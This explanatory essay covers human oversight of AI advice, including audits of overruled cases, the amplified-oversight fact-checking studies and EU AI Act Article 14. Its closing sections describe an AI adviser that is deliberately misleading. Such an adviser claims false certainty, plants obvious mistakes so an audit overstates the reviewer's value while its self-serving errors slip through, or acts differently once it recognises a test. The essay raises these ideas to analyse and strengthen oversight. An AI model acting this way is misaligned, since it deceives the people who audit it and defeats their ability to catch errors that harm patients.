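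Overruling the AI can help in some kinds of case even when it lowers accuracy overall. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 overruled cases the doctor knew something from the patient's history that the AI lacked, and the AI was wrong in 14 of them. In the other 30, the doctor simply read the X-ray differently, and the AI was wrong in six. If the doctor overruled the AI only in cases of the first kind, accuracy would rise by 0.8 percentage points instead of falling by one. The hospital should check such a pattern on new patients, since overruling will seem to help in some kinds of case only by luck.

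By auditing overruled cases, the hospital can learn whether the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's. To learn whether they are also more accurate than the doctor's own, it has to record what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, then audit the cases where the doctor switched to the AI's answer. If the doctor switched in a share r of all cases and the AI was right in a share p of those, the advice changed the doctor's accuracy by r × (2p − 1). The pair achieves complementarity exactly when this change and the change from overruling the AI are both positive.

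In some settings, nobody learns the outcome of an overruled case. If an AI recommends a loan and a bank employee refuses it, the bank can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid. It could find out by granting a few such loans at random. A hospital can find out more easily if it can give a further test to every patient in an overruled case.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives a rough idea of q for people who overrule an AI whenever they disagree with it. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. So when exactly one side was right, it was the people 45% of the time. Always using the people's answer instead of Sonnet's would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. These people had not seen Sonnet's answers, so these figures don't measure how well they would have chosen when to overrule it.

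### Past success as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues ask when someone affected by a decision, such as a patient or a regulator, has good reason to accept what a person and an AI decided together. They draw on computational reliabilism, a philosophical theory under which one may accept the output of a computational process if it usually gives adequate results for the task. This is a looser idea of reliability than the one in the theorem. They propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a particular way of working together is reliable in this looser sense.

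It is only one kind of evidence. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can outperform it, but a doctor who always defers to it is still part of a reliable process. Complementarity is not enough either, since a team of poor forecasters can achieve it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want evidence of two other kinds as well:

- The process should meet the standards of its field. For example, the hospital should have tested it on patients like its own and chosen a suitable balance between missed illnesses and false alarms.
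- The institution should train its staff, record when they overrule the AI, report incidents and tell users when the AI changes.

They also ask whether a gain is worth what it takes to achieve. A team that is slightly more accurate but much slower to make each decision may not be worth having.

This proposal fits the theorem fairly well, because it relies on a record of outcomes instead of trying to infer from two forecasts which agent to follow. It has the weaknesses of any track record, and it needs an unusually detailed one. The hospital would have to store the doctor's and the AI's separate forecasts, any later revisions and the final decision, which few hospitals would otherwise have a reason to do.

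### Advisers that make different mistakes

Developers could try to build an AI whose mistakes differ from the overseer's. This gives the overseer more mistakes to correct, but it doesn't show where they are. Suppose a doctor is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and an AI about 900:

| Patients both get wrong | Only the doctor is right | Only the AI is right | Share of disagreements where the AI is wrong |
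|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 33% |

The second AI makes twice as many mistakes that the doctor could correct. But a doctor who overrules it at every disagreement still loses 100 correct decisions, as with the first. If a doctor and an AI are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, however different their mistakes are.

Differences between an AI's mistakes and a person's are more useful if they follow a pattern that the overseer can recognise beforehand. For example, a hospital could train an AI mainly on adults and leave decisions about children to the doctor. The hospital would still need patient outcomes to confirm that the doctor makes better decisions about children than the AI does.

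People may already differ from AI models more than the models differ from one another. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who always chose the right answer when either was right would have scored 78% to 79% choosing between a person's answer and a model's, and 75% choosing between the two models' answers. This is a good reason to keep people among the checkers. However, the prompts that Byun and Wilder used to make models err differently from people had little effect.

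### Proofs that a computer can check

An AI can sometimes give the overseer a proof as well as a recommendation. If it writes the proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the AI or understand its reasoning. This can bring the overseer close to the certainty that the theorem requires. If the checker wrongly accepts a proof in one case in 10,000, its errors cause at most one wrong decision in 10,000.

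A proof establishes only the property it states. Suppose an AI writes the software for a drug pump and proves that the pump can never deliver more than 10 milligrams an hour. The overseer can be nearly certain of this if the pump's hardware works as the proof assumes. But the proof doesn't show whether 10 milligrams is safe for a particular patient, or whether the patient needs the drug. The overseer has to choose the property or at least read it carefully, because an AI could prove a property that is true but doesn't matter.

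A proof also needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. We can define exactly what it means for a program to stay below a limit, but we have no such definition for proving that a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. Audits are therefore more realistic for most of the decisions in the experiments described earlier.

### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform human experts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for pursuing complementarity in this setting. In it, a team at Google DeepMind tested amplified oversight on 1,918 factual statements that Gemini had written for users. An AI fact-checker judged each statement up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of its judgments that agreed with that verdict.

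The AI was right about 87.7% of the statements, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 statements where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those statements and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where people did better, which was not the case in the later studies on other tasks.

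Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence statements. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their accuracy. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right but lowered their accuracy when it was wrong.

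With this help, a new majority vote raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the increase may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, combined accuracy reached 90.3% with practised people who had no help. In that round, the search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same statements they used to measure the gain, so a hospital or company copying the method should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

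Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes the better judge overall. AI may still have unexpected weaknesses. People's values change, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. An AI judge might also sabotage its own assessments, and society has far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. The experiment is relevant only to the first reason.

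### The argument over human review

Critics of human review can use the formula to show that a reviewer who is wrong in most of the cases where they overrule the AI makes decisions worse, and that more reviewers will be in that position as the AI improves. A reviewer who accepts everything doesn't improve accuracy, but other people may take their signature as proof of a second check. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor accepts all of its answers, the error rate stays at 5%, but patients who assume that the doctor catches half of the mistakes will believe it is 2.5%. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports the complaint that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

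Supporters can reply that review has purposes besides accuracy. A patient harmed by a wrong decision needs somebody who can explain it and answer for it, and it would be unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a decision the doctor had no power to change. People also need a way to contest a decision, for instance by pointing out that the AI used someone else's records. Ferrario and colleagues add that good average accuracy can hide high error rates for some groups of patients, so an institution needs somebody whose job is to look for those high error rates.

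Review may also prevent rare disasters, which hardly affect average accuracy. Over 10,000 patients, the doctor who overrules the AI for 5% of them with a q of 40% makes 100 more mistakes than the AI would alone. But if the doctor also prevents one disaster as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the review is well worth having. An ordinary audit could hardly confirm this because such cases are so rare. The hospital could instead plant a few test cases with serious errors and count how many the doctor notices.

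These benefits don't generally require a reviewer who can change any decision for any reason. A hospital whose audit finds a q well below one half could let the doctor overrule the AI only where severe harm is possible or where the doctor has information the AI lacks. It could also name someone responsible for the decision to use the AI, and give patients a right to a fresh assessment by a doctor. This would keep most of what supporters value and avoid many of the extra mistakes. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should make every serious decision about another person even if accuracy suffers, but an audit can't settle that moral question.

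### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
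- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The duty does not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the original date for these uses was 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

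Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but not that their interventions make decisions more accurate. It therefore doesn't require complementarity, although Jain and colleagues say it does. A company could satisfy the article's wording with overseers whose q is 40%, unless their mistakes create the risks the article is meant to reduce.

Awareness of automation bias could even lower accuracy. An overseer repeatedly warned against trusting the AI too much may overrule it more often without getting better at choosing when. In the earlier example, overruling twice as many cases with the same q would double the loss to two percentage points. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address system design and context of use as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case will probably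 accept most recommendations, however well the provider has explained the danger.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These reviewers can overturn a match but not a non-match. If acting on a false match is nine times as bad as missing a true one, it is worth rejecting a match whenever the chance that the AI is wrong is above 10%, so the rule may well lower accuracy and still be justified.

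### Advisers that may mislead

The theorem assumes that advisers are calibrated, but an adviser trying to bring about a particular decision may not be. A forecast of 100% from such an adviser doesn't guarantee that the answer is yes. The exception for certainty then becomes a weakness, because a doctor who always defers to a certain AI lets the AI decide any case it chooses by claiming certainty. It is no safer for the doctor to accept the AI's advice unless she is certain herself. If her certainty is justified, she will do at least as well as the AI's advice, but that advice may be deliberately bad.

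A misleading adviser can also spoil an audit of overruled cases. Take the doctor who overrules the AI for 50 of 1,000 patients and corrects 20 mistakes. Suppose the AI adds 30 obvious mistakes on purpose, and the doctor corrects them all. The doctor has then overruled it 80 times and been right 50 times, which raises q from 40% to 62.5%. The audit would show that the doctor adds two percentage points of accuracy, although the final decisions are the same as before. The mistakes that serve the AI's goal could be among the cases that the doctor accepted, so the hospital needs to audit a random sample of those too.

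Competition between advisers might help. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own aims. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's, even if no single adviser's does. In mathematical terms, if u is the value of an outcome to the user and Uᵢ its value to adviser i, there must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the world

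|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Suppose half of a doctor's patients need drug X and half need drug Y. The right drug gives a patient a benefit of 1, and the wrong one gives 0.5. Each drug's maker sponsors an AI. Each AI's payoff is the patients' average benefit, plus 0.4 if every patient gets its sponsor's drug or minus 0.4 if every patient gets the rival's.

| Advice the doctor follows | Average benefit to patients | Value to X's AI | Value to Y's AI |
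|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Always Y | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| The right drug | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each AI's values favor recommending its own sponsor's drug every time. But if the doctor can test both AIs and follow the better one, Y's AI gains by giving honest advice when X's AI does not, because the doctor will then follow Y's AI. The same is true with the roles reversed. The average of the two AIs' values equals the benefit to patients because their biases cancel, so ε is zero.

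The general proof uses the same reasoning. Assume the advisers have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own behaviour. Suppose the user is worse off by more than 2ε than with a perfectly aligned adviser, one that wants exactly what the user wants. Any adviser could then copy the perfectly aligned one, and the user would choose it. Since no adviser would gain by doing this, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that would result. The present outcome therefore also scores at least as high on the weighted average of their values. But that average is within ε of the user's own values for each outcome, so the user can't be worse off by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

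This guarantee applies when the user tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all of them on every case, provided that one perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different aims.

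The assumption about the average is easier to meet than perfect alignment, but it fails if both AIs have the same sponsor or if every developer profits from more treatment. The biases then don't cancel, and competition won't remove them. Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on survey answers and found that a weighted mix of nine language models' opinions matched individual people better than the best single model did. They also simulated markets with up to six advisers, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Neither test involved AI systems trying to deceive anyone.

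The proofs also depend on demanding assumptions. The user must know how each adviser behaves and draw the correct conclusions from its advice. The advisers must reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard even to compute, and must keep to the behaviour that the user tested. Collina and colleagues justify this last assumption by pointing out that a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. But a model with fixed weights can still act differently when it recognises a test, and the doctor would then be choosing between advisers based on how they behave when tested.
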